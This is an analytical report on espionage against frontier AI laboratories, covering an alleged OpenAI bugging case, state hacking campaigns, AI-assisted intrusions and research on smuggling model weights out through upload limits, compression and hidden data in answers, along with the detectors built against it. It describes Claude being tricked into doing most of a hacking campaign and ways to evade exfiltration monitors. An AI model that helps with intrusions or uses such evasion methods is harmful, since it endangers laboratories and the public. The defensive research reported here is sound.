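In November prosecutors said they had found more material on Alfozan's personal computer. It held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings made at OpenAI throughout September, many of them with discussions of possible trade secrets, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). If they are right, someone was recording meetings for weeks before OpenAI found the device. At least one recording included representatives of a foreign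 government, and some came with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). Prosecutors also say that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

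Prosecutors say Alfozan exchanged messages with the Saudi communications ministry and was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his shares had vested. The day after his arrest, his wife and son left the United States on one-way tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, according to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his entire bail.

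To explain the travel, his lawyers said that the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia and that he had bought their original tickets more than two weeks before the recorders were allegedly installed. That timing helps him less if the recordings run throughout September, as prosecutors now say. His lawyers also pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was about to have his citizenship interview.

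Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in custody as a flight risk, but on 24 November agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, adding that the government "doesn't have that". The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. They asked a federal judge to return him to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. Jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

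The contacts make a Saudi role worth investigating, but they don't establish one. A government building an AI industry has an ordinary reason to court a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, so a job offer doesn't show that it told him to plant a microphone. Officials paid for his family's flights, which shows that they wanted to help after the arrest. To connect them to the recordings, prosecutors would need evidence that an official requested, paid for or received the recordings.

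### How likely is it that a laboratory has a spy?

Suppose each person at a laboratory independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a source for a foreign service. The chance of at least one source among 1,000 employees is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If only 50 people have access to the weights, the chance of at least one source among them is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The 0.1 per cent figure is an assumption used only to illustrate the calculation, and the result changes a great deal with the figure chosen. Nobody outside the intelligence services has the data to estimate it, and court cases include only the sources who were caught.

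| Chance per person | 20 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | 39% | Over 99% |

The chance of becoming a source also differs from person to person. An intelligence service that wants weights will concentrate on the people who can reach them, so each of the 50 may be at greater risk than the average employee. If each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one source among them would be 39 per cent rather than 5 per cent. Careful vetting of the 50 would lower that figure. OpenAI and Anthropic have both hired from the US intelligence community to strengthen their defences, as Constantin reports.

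Independence between sources is also an assumption, and probably a false one. A source can suggest colleagues to approach, a round of redundancies can give hundreds of people a grievance at once, and a weakness in vetting can let in several agents. Sources are therefore likely to cluster, with none at some laboratories and several at others.

As an extreme example, suppose a laboratory has a 5 per cent chance of being a serious target. Each employee has a 2 per cent chance of being a source if the laboratory is a serious target, and no chance otherwise. The average chance per person is still 0.1 per cent (0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001). But the chance of at least one source among 1,000 employees falls from 63 per cent to 5 per cent, because 95 per cent of the time there are none. Among the 50 people with access to weights, it falls only from about 5 per cent to 3 per cent.

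Clustering matters most where access to the weights requires two people's approval. If the risks are independent, the chance of two or more sources among the 50 is about 0.12 per cent. In the clustered example it is 1.3 per cent, about 11 times as high, so requiring a second person gives less protection than it would if the risks were independent. A service that has already recruited one of the 50 has a good reason to look for another, and its first source can help choose that person.

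## What can signals intelligence and hacking obtain?

Encryption now hides most of the content of a laboratory's communications, so intercepting them seldom produces weights. Interception is much more useful for identifying the people, passwords and machines that lead to the weights. Hackers can steal the weights themselves if they reach the systems that store them. Chinese groups have broken into the kinds of companies that laboratories depend on, including a cloud provider and several telephone carriers.

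### What an eavesdropper can collect

To eavesdrop, an intelligence service taps a cable, gets help from a telephone company or listens to radio signals, and copies the traffic. The target is unlikely to notice, because nothing changes on its own computers.

Most internet traffic is now encrypted, meaning that software scrambles it so that only someone with the right key can read it. An eavesdropper can still collect metadata, which is information about a communication rather than its content. This includes which addresses a laboratory's computers contact, when they do so, and how much data moves. For example, a huge transfer to the same data centre every few weeks might show where a laboratory sends its finished models.

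Telephones reveal more than computers do. A mobile phone has to register with nearby masts to receive calls, so the phone company has a rough record of where each customer goes. It also has a list of whom they call. Its equipment handles ordinary calls and text messages in readable form, whereas apps such as Signal encrypt messages from one phone to the other. An engineer who texts a colleague about a failed training run, or who receives a login code by text, relies on the security of every company that carries the message.

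Eavesdroppers can rarely intercept weights in readable form. Weights cross a network only when the laboratory copies them, for instance from a training site to its inference servers, and proper encryption makes the intercepted data unreadable. Without that encryption, an eavesdropper could capture an entire two-terabyte model in under half an hour at ten gigabits per second.

### The taps on Google's data centres

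A large and technically skilled company has left such a link unencrypted before. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had tapped the lines on which Google and Yahoo moved data between their overseas data centres. The programme, code-named MUSCULAR and run with Britain's GCHQ, collected 181 million records in one 30-day period, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers*. The records ranged from metadata to the content of messages, according to MPR News' *NSA broke into Yahoo, Google data centers* (2013).

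Google had encrypted the connection between Gmail and its users since 2010, but it kept copies of their e-mails in several data centres and sent those copies between the centres unencrypted. The two agencies intercepted this traffic through a cable or switch belonging to an unnamed telecommunications provider, so they did not need to break into Google's computers.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded that the agency did not have access to Google's servers. That could be true without contradicting the Post's story, which described taps on the lines between the servers. Alexander did not directly address whether the NSA collected data in transit.

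Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was "outraged" and had not known about the programme. Google was already encrypting the links. It had approved the project in 2012 and sped it up in June 2013, after the first Snowden disclosures, according to HeraldNet's *Google tries to thwart Internet spying*, published the month before the taps became public. After the Post printed more of the NSA's slides, a Google security engineer announced that all the traffic shown in them was now encrypted, according to Techdirt's *Pissed Off Google Security Guys Issue FU To NSA*.

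The episode shows that connections a company considers internal can be vulnerable. A laboratory that trains models in one place and serves users from another also sends its most valuable files over long-distance lines, and other companies own some of the equipment along the way.

A determined intelligence service can get around encryption, but doing so takes more work. As HeraldNet explains, agencies can steal the keys, try to break the code with supercomputers, or influence encryption standards to make them weaker. They can also hack the computer or phone at either end, where the message has to be readable. These methods take too much effort to use on everyone, so a service will reserve them for a few important targets. Christopher Soghoian, then a security expert at the American Civil Liberties Union, described the aim of encryption as "making dragnet surveillance impossible". A frontier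 laboratory should expect to be one of the important targets.

An intelligence service can also store encrypted traffic until it can decrypt it. According to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries were already doing this, and said AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that put existing encryption at risk. The agency did not name the companies or the affected algorithms. In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, it said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

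Some secrets lose their value faster than others while an intelligence service waits to decrypt them. Weights captured in 2026 and decrypted in 2032 would belong to a badly outdated model, but a private message about an engineer's debts or affair might still be useful for blackmail.

### Breaking in

Hackers target data where the laboratory stores it. Their access depends on which machine they compromise and what its user has permission to see.

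| Target | Interception | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and their contacts | Call records, locations, unprotected messages | Staff directories, calendars, e-mail |
| Plans and know-how | Unprotected calls and texts | Chat, e-mail, design documents |
| Code and architecture | Little, unless a link is unencrypted | Code repositories, developers' machines |
| Weights | Only from an unencrypted link, or with the key | Storage, checkpoints, backups, inference servers |

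The simplest way for a hacker to get in is to log in with an employee's password. The hacker's activity then looks like the employee's, at least until the hacker does something unusual. According to the security company CrowdStrike, one Chinese group tried passwords on accounts at more than 340 organisations, most of them American.

Hackers can also get in through flaws in network equipment. Routers and firewalls are exposed to attack because they connect a company's internal network to the internet, and they often can't run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops. A hacker who controls one can watch traffic and move on to other machines.

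An attacker can also compromise a supplier and exploit its customers' trust, as Russia's SVR did with the software company SolarWinds. Suppliers attract hackers because one break-in can give access to many customers. In 2026 attackers compromised a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). For an AI laboratory, the most important suppliers are cloud providers.

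Tampering with hardware is harder to arrange because someone has to alter a component or its built-in software before the equipment reaches the customer. The alteration may survive even if the customer wipes the disks and reinstalls the software. But it leaves physical evidence, and the intelligence service has to know which machine will end up where, so it makes more sense against a few valuable computers than against a whole company.

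Most employees' accounts can't open the storage that holds the weights. After breaking in, a hacker still has to find an account that can, or a forgotten copy of the weights, and then move the file out.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023, hackers read the e-mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people around the world. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone. The fullest public account, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), attributes the attack to a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China.

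When someone logs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. Other machines accept any pass with a valid signature. Storm-0558 had obtained one of the signing keys and was making its own passes. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and planned to retire it in March 2021, but had put this off. Because of a separate flaw, passes signed with it also opened the mailboxes of businesses and governments. Together, the key and the flaw gave the hackers access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud e-mail service.

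The hackers got into the first mailboxes in May and had access to some of them for at least six weeks. The State Department was the first victim to notice, on 15 June, when a rule its security team had written detected unusual access to mail. The rule depended on a detailed log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service.

The theft of the key went undetected for longer, possibly for years. Microsoft realised in late June that someone was using the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when they had got it. The theft could have happened at any time between the key's creation in 2016 and the attacks of May 2023. Microsoft's investigators drew up 46 hypotheses, including theft by an insider when the key was created and a secret quantum computer that could break the encryption. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable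 and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

The stolen key gave the hackers access to mailboxes but not to the storage where a laboratory would keep its weights. Better passwords would not have protected an AI company that had its e-mail on the service, because the hackers didn't need passwords. OpenAI's research machines ran on Microsoft's cloud as of June 2024, so Microsoft's security matters to at least one leading laboratory for much more than e-mail.

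Security companies also connect Storm-0558 to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies, and to the 2011 theft of secret keys from RSA, whose devices generated login codes for tens of millions of people. Given that history, the group was probably looking for the key or one like it.

### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Another Chinese government-backed group, Salt Typhoon, hacked telephone companies to intercept communications. It compromised hundreds of companies, including AT&T, Verizon and Charter, to collect phone records and intelligence on senior American officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). The break-ins gave China some of the access that the American government has by law.

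The breach also threatened the systems the FBI uses for wiretaps. An intelligence service that could see the FBI's wiretap targets might learn which of its spies were in danger and warn them. If one of those spies worked at an AI laboratory, the hackers could protect that source without breaking into the laboratory's network.

Salt Typhoon had hundreds of victims, so no single figure can describe how long it went undetected. The New York Times called the compromise prolonged, according to IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026). T-Mobile did better than most. Its staff searched for suspicious activity for months in 2024, then found a compromised system in a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. The head of cybersecurity and three colleagues went there and cut its cable. SC Media credits early detection with sparing the company a widespread breach.

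The US government was warned in about 2022 that poor security in the national telecoms networks had created a "perilous" situation (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). In August 2026, a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). One of their networks appeared on routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. This is a reason to investigate the carrier, but it doesn't show that the carrier took part, because traffic crosses many networks on its way.

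A third group, Volt Typhoon, built a new hacking network after American authorities disrupted its earlier one. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers traced the operation over three years and that it targeted government, defence and infrastructure. Unnamed sources said it had also affected Energy Department facilities. Los Alamos, which holds a copy of OpenAI's o3, belongs to that department, but it runs the model on a classified network, and these reports contain no evidence that the hackers were there.

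### Attacks on the technology sector

The Microsoft and Salt Typhoon cases show that Chinese groups can break into well-defended organisations, but government officials were the main targets in both. There is less evidence about AI companies.

The most quoted figure comes from CrowdStrike, which in June 2026 reported that, from April 2025 to March 2026, groups linked to China were responsible for more than 58 per cent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions it attributed in the technology sector. CrowdStrike's technology sector includes makers of computer hardware and chips, software companies, and IT services and consulting firms, so an intrusion at a small consultancy counts as much as one at a frontier laboratory. The figure also counts intrusions regardless of what the hackers were after or whether they got it.

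TechInformed reported that North Korean groups accounted for 22 per cent, Iranian groups for 14.6 per cent and Russian groups for 4.9 per cent. These shares are consistent with a total as small as 41 intrusions, split 24, 9, 6 and 2, but also with larger totals. If the true total is close to 41, Russia's share represents only two or three intrusions and is very little evidence of how hard Russia is trying.

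CrowdStrike left Famous Chollima, a North Korean group that places fake IT workers, out of the breakdown because its activity would have swamped everyone else's. The group accounted for 47 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions in which a person was operating inside the victim's systems. If China's 58 per cent share is of the same kind of intrusion, including Famous Chollima would reduce it to about 31 per cent.

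CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, which gives it a reason to present the threat as large, but it can also see inside many companies' networks, which few independent researchers can do. Its summary of the findings describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target" for China, an inference from Beijing's stated priorities. Adam Meyers, who runs the company's intelligence operations, went further and said that Chinese espionage demonstrates "that AI capabilities are the prize adversaries are after". The published percentages don't demonstrate that, because they don't separate AI from the rest of the sector.

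Intrusions by state-linked groups into cloud systems rose by 266 per cent in 2025, according to CrowdStrike's annual threat report, cited in eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026). The significance of the rise is hard to judge without the starting number, but any increase is bad news for laboratories that keep their weights in the cloud.

The security company Proofpoint has described a campaign much closer to the AI industry (Stan, 2026, *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*). In February 2026, hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and e-mailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank, asking for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July, they used the names of two former government officials, including former White House technology adviser Lynne Parker, to invite experts to join a fake AI policy panel.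 Later messages carried malicious files or tried to trick people into revealing their passwords.

Proofpoint linked the group, which it calls TA419, to China by its malware, servers and choice of targets. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking. The hackers approached fewer than ten people, at think tanks, universities and law firms. Proofpoint concluded that they wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than to steal technology, so the campaign is not evidence of an attempt to steal Anthropic's models. But it shows that the hackers had studied the field closely enough to know whose name would get a reply, and they could send the same e-mail to an engineer.

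### What AI adds to the attacker's capacity

Hacking a large organisation used to need many skilled people, which limited how many targets even a rich state could attack at once. AI models can now do much of that work. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by presenting the attacks to Claude as legitimate security tests. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that did not work.

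Anthropic could see that campaign because the attackers used its service, and it closed their accounts. Hackers have since found ways to depend less on American companies. In July 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free tool that directs AI agents through the stages of an attack, intended for companies testing their own defences. It works with whichever model the user connects. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and did not refuse requests. Some intrusions went from first targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. The engineer withdrew the code in October, but copies still circulate.

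On 4 December 2026 the New York Times reported that American officials had become more confident that hackers linked to China had used Artex to breach government systems. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) describes the networks as sensitive. IANS identifies them as an unclassified system that the CIA and other agencies use to analyse public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Agriculture Department. It remains unclear how serious the breaches were. None of the agencies had publicly said who was responsible, and the Chinese embassy accused Washington of spreading disinformation.

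CrowdStrike had already reported in October that a China-connected group had used Artex against more than 200 organisations, including American semiconductor and defence companies. Anthropic's 2025 case involved about 30. The two campaigns are too different to indicate a trend, but either would have required a large team without AI.

Artex typically attacks publicly known flaws that the victim has not yet fixed. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports that tools of this kind increase the speed and number of attacks but do not change the techniques. A laboratory that installs security updates within hours is therefore much less exposed than its smaller suppliers, which are more numerous and may take weeks.

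Speed also has drawbacks. "You're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth," said Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes hacking tools, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*. A burst of automated attacks is likely to set off alarms, which is a much bigger problem for a service that needs weeks inside a laboratory to find and copy the weights than for a criminal who wants customer records the same day. AI probably helps such a service most at the start, by getting hackers into dozens of suppliers from which people can choose the most promising.

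*Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Google's researchers found hackers linked to China installing AI models inside cloud networks they had already breached, which makes the activity harder to detect. In September, Anthropic (2026) described a Russian group, apparently the one Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, that used AI for much of its operation against Ukrainian and European government targets, from writing its tools to sending deceptive e-mails.

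### How spies and hackers help each other

Stolen phone records can help an intelligence service choose whom to recruit. They can show that an engineer has started calling a divorce lawyer or a debt adviser, or talks every week to a relative in China. Location data can show who regularly drives to the data centre. A case officer who has this information before the first meeting can skip most of the slow work of finding out who has access and what might persuade them.

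Insiders can also help hackers by giving them access. North Korea's IT workers are the clearest large-scale example. The US Justice Department said in June 2025 that they had obtained remote jobs at more than 100 American companies, and the FBI had warned that January that some had used their access to steal proprietary data, according to TechInformed. An intelligence service could use the same method to steal a model, and its hackers would start with a company laptop and a valid login.

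This also makes thefts harder to investigate. The log of a break-in looks much the same whether an employee lost a password or sold it, which is one reason Microsoft's investigators had to consider an insider. An intelligence service can let the victim blame hackers for what a source did. It can also read the security team's e-mail to find out whether anyone suspects the source.

Hackers need human help most when a laboratory has disconnected a computer from outside networks, because someone then has to carry a device in or the data out.

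## Could weights be copied out of a data centre unnoticed?

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre through its internet connection or on a disk that someone carries out. A remote hacker can use only the connection, so the size of the file can be a serious obstacle if the laboratory limits outgoing traffic. File size is hardly an obstacle for someone with physical access to the machines.

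### How long the transfer takes

The size of a weights file is the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. One trillion weights at 8 bits each come to 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

Published models show that this is a realistic size. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3*). Its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), or about 4.5 bits per weight. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.65 trillion weights (NVIDIA, 2026) and would take up 1.65 terabytes at 8 bits each. Laboratories rarely publish the sizes of their closed models.

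| Model | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabyte per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights at 8 bits | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 9 days | 1,000 days |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 14 days | 1,560 days |
| 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits | 3.6 TB | 8 hours | 33 days | 3,600 days |

An ordinary office connection can carry one gigabit per second, fast enough for a thief to copy any of these models overnight if transfers are not limited. Under a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying the smallest would take nearly three years, and its owner would probably have replaced it several times by then.

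### Limiting what can leave

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary" limits on the data flowing out of the systems that hold its weights. Such limits slow a theft and make it easier to detect, because a thief trying to copy the weights quickly has to use an unusual amount of bandwidth. Anthropic expected to tighten the limits until stealing weights undetected became very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It had not yet reached that point, and it designed its security mainly to stop skilled non-state attackers.

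A server that answers users can't have an upload limit of zero, and a popular service has to send out a lot of text. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generates about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 gigabytes a day. A thief who could use all of that capacity would copy out a one-terabyte model in under two days. The limit also has to cover the whole service, because a thousand servers each allowed one gigabyte a day could together send out the same model in a day.

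Greenblatt argues for limits by comparing the size of a model with all the text it will ever produce. Suppose GPT-6 took up 100 terabytes and wrote a short book for every person on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the laboratory could compress that text to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, so a thief who used every answer to smuggle out weights would get only a tenth of the model.

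Both numbers look optimistic. A small experiment reported in the post got below one bit per token, but reaching 0.1 seemed unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the model. Kimi K3 is also about 64 times smaller than the imagined GPT-6, and a smaller model is easier to hide in the same amount of text. Greenblatt, who said he was not a security expert, guessed a 25 per cent chance that limits could cheaply force thieves to break in physically, and a 60 per cent chance that the limits would be a useful defence even without guaranteeing that.

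A laboratory can set a tighter limit if it sends less text, for example by keeping a model's hidden reasoning inside the data centre or by shortening the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) asked a model to rewrite its answers briefly, then compressed the result to 3 or 4 per cent of the original size. That would reduce 600 gigabytes a day to about 20.

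In a much more extreme method, a small model outside the protected servers drafts an answer and asks a large model ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. With this help, the small model closed between 7 and 72 per cent of the gap to the large one, depending on the test. But it did nearly as well on most tests when it answered its own questions, and better on a set of competition maths problems. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the extra thinking, so ten bits are a poor substitute for a frontier model's answer.

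*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the strictest published proposal. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels, meant to withstand an OC5 attacker. Under the draft standard, hardware caps the outgoing data, so the cap holds even if hackers control the software undetected. The laboratory itself would have to move its weights between sites on encrypted disks. The draft assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave, and calls for other controls where it isn't. A model that only a laboratory's own researchers use could meet that condition much more easily than a public chatbot.

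### What compression changes

A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, and a public version of Kimi K3, *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, stores most of its weights in about 2.5 bits each. A thief may be able to compress a model further than a company would, because the stolen file doesn't have to run quickly and can be extensively repaired after it arrives.

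Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, studied how much this helps. Their attacker has already broken into a server that answers users and can read the weights, but can't physically reach the machine. The laboratory inspects all outgoing traffic and has no spare bandwidth, so the attacker has to hide the weights inside answers sent to fake accounts. The time needed, in days, is:

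T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits each account receives per day, N is the number of fake accounts, and s is the share of those bits that can carry hidden data. For a model like GPT-4, Brown and colleagues assumed 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, up to 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of up to 10 per cent. With the upper figures, the formula gives these times:

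| What each account receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The type of output affects the risk of weights being copied out unnoticed even more than compression does. A laboratory can reduce this risk by generating voice and video on separate machines and limiting what the language model's servers send to them.

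Brown and colleagues also assumed a 0.1 per cent chance per day that the laboratory would detect the attack. On that assumption, compression raises the chance of a successful text-only theft from about 0.2 per cent to 83 per cent. If the daily chance of detection were 1 per cent instead, a theft using compression would succeed only about 15 per cent of the time.

The study also did not test any model's abilities at compression as high as 32-fold. The main experiment used Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model that scored 56.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After being reduced to 1.15 bits per weight, about a fourteenth of its original size, and then retrained, it scored 54.9. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4. Random guessing would score about 25, so the 0.58-bit version had lost roughly a quarter of the original's margin above chance.

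A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at 1.5 bits per weight, though it received only a twentieth as much retraining. The study's figures of 100-fold compression and more are based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but Brown and colleagues did not test what that model could still do. The close match is encouraging for a thief, because bigger models seemed easier to compress, but it doesn't show that a frontier model would keep its abilities after compression.

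All these ratios are relative to 16 bits per weight, but some models now use fewer. Kimi K3 already uses about 4.5, so reducing it to 1.15 would shrink the file by a factor of only about four, to around 400 gigabytes.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences:

- Training a model to be harder to compress increased the size of the compressed file by only 3 to 10 per cent.
- Regularly rearranging the weights, without changing the model's answers, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces copied at different times. The researchers found a cheap way to undo this for one layer, but recovering a whole model was much harder.
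- A hidden mark in the weights can record when and where a copy was made. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived some further training, though nobody tried to remove it deliberately.

They considered the mark the most promising defence because it is cheap and reliable. It would help a laboratory trace a leak, but it can't stop one. To read the mark, the laboratory has to get hold of the stolen weights, and it would have no opportunity to do so if a foreign intelligence service kept the model to itself.

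### Checking that answers are genuine

To hide weights in a model's answers, a thief has to change the answers. A simple filter can flag unnatural-looking text, but a capable thief can hide data in ordinary sentences. A better check is to generate the answer again and compare the two. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one using random numbers. If the laboratory records the seed, the starting value used to generate those numbers, it can repeat the calculation on a trusted machine and should get the same answer.

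Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proposed checking a random sample of answers this way. Untampered answers occasionally differ between runs too, because chips can add numbers in a different order and round them differently, so a thief can hide a little data among those differences. On a 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers calculated that the check cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the original. With about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. The method assumes that the thief can't tamper with the logs or the trusted machine, or predict which answers the laboratory will check.

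Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that the 2025 rule raised an alarm on nearly every stream of legitimate traffic and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. The comparison may be a little unfair, since the 2025 proposal didn't specify how to combine evidence over time and the 2026 tests counted the first token rated dangerous as an alarm.

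Their own detector adds up weak evidence over many answers. It caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. Thieves who knew the seed were harder to catch. The detector always caught them on one model when they hid 0.026 bits per token, but never caught them on another at 0.030 bits within the 250 answers tested.

At 0.03 bits per token, sending a one-terabyte model would take about 260 trillion tokens. That is roughly five years of output at the rate Altman gave, even if the thief controlled every answer. If the thief first compressed the model to 1.15 bits per weight, sending it would take about nine months. But Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still get out. A 256-bit encryption key would need only about 8,500 tokens, or a few long answers.

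These checks can also reveal software faults, which gives laboratories another reason to install them. A related method, *DiFR* (2025), can detect within 300 tokens whether a provider has substituted a more heavily compressed version of its model.

### Who is actually hindered

An employee or technician who can connect a drive to the right machine avoids every limit on network traffic. A portable drive that writes one gigabyte per second can copy a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes, and compression would save a few of those. The studies by Brown and colleagues and by Rinberg and colleagues both exclude this kind of thief.

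Encryption is a better defence here, because a disk full of encrypted weights is useless without the key. But chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, so someone who can tamper with a running machine may be able to steal them. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 experts what the field should work on. Their ten most important priorities included hardware that protects data while a chip is using it and a tamper-proof module for storing weights. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of current commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against.

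Some insiders can also help without going near the hardware. A network administrator might raise the limit or approve a large transfer that looks like routine work. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to weights, and said in 2025 that it still had to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

The size of the weights file mainly hinders remote hackers who have no help inside, and only where the laboratory tightly limits outgoing data. It should stop most criminal gangs, which need a quick return. A state-backed group can wait for months, but with every extra week the laboratory has another chance to notice and the model becomes less valuable. A top intelligence service would probably look for a way around the limit, such as a forgotten checkpoint on a less protected server or a technician willing to carry out a disk.

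Hackers who control the server may not need to take the weights. Redwood Research points out that they could run the model on that server and keep the answers, at least until someone noticed. They could also take code and design documents, which are far too small for these limits to stop.

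## How do stolen weights compare with stolen know-how and with distillation?

Stolen weights give a thief one complete, working model, while stolen know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is cheaper and safer than either kind of theft, but it copies only some of a model's abilities and works only if outsiders can query the model. American companies and agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale.

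| | Weights | Know-how | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A long operation, then chips to run the model | Anything from one conversation to a long operation, then chips, data and engineers | Fees for the answers, then the cost of training |
| Risk | Prison for an insider, and a large file to move | Prison for an insider, but a conversation may leave no trace | Mostly closed accounts |
| What it gives | The whole model, released or not | One method or design at a time | Chosen skills of a model that outsiders can use |
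| How long the gain lasts | Months at the front, though the copy keeps working | Weeks to years, across several models | Until the next release, but the developer can repeat it |

### How distillation works

Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. A developer that wants its student to get better at fixing software might proceed like this:

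1. It opens accounts with the teacher's owner or buys access from a reseller.
2. It writes tens of thousands of software problems, often by having a model vary a few examples.
3. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning if possible. Many American laboratories hide this reasoning, so some distillers ask the teacher to write out how it might have reached an answer.
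4. It throws out wrong answers, for instance by running the code.
5. It trains the student on the rest, tests it, and writes new problems where the student is still weak.

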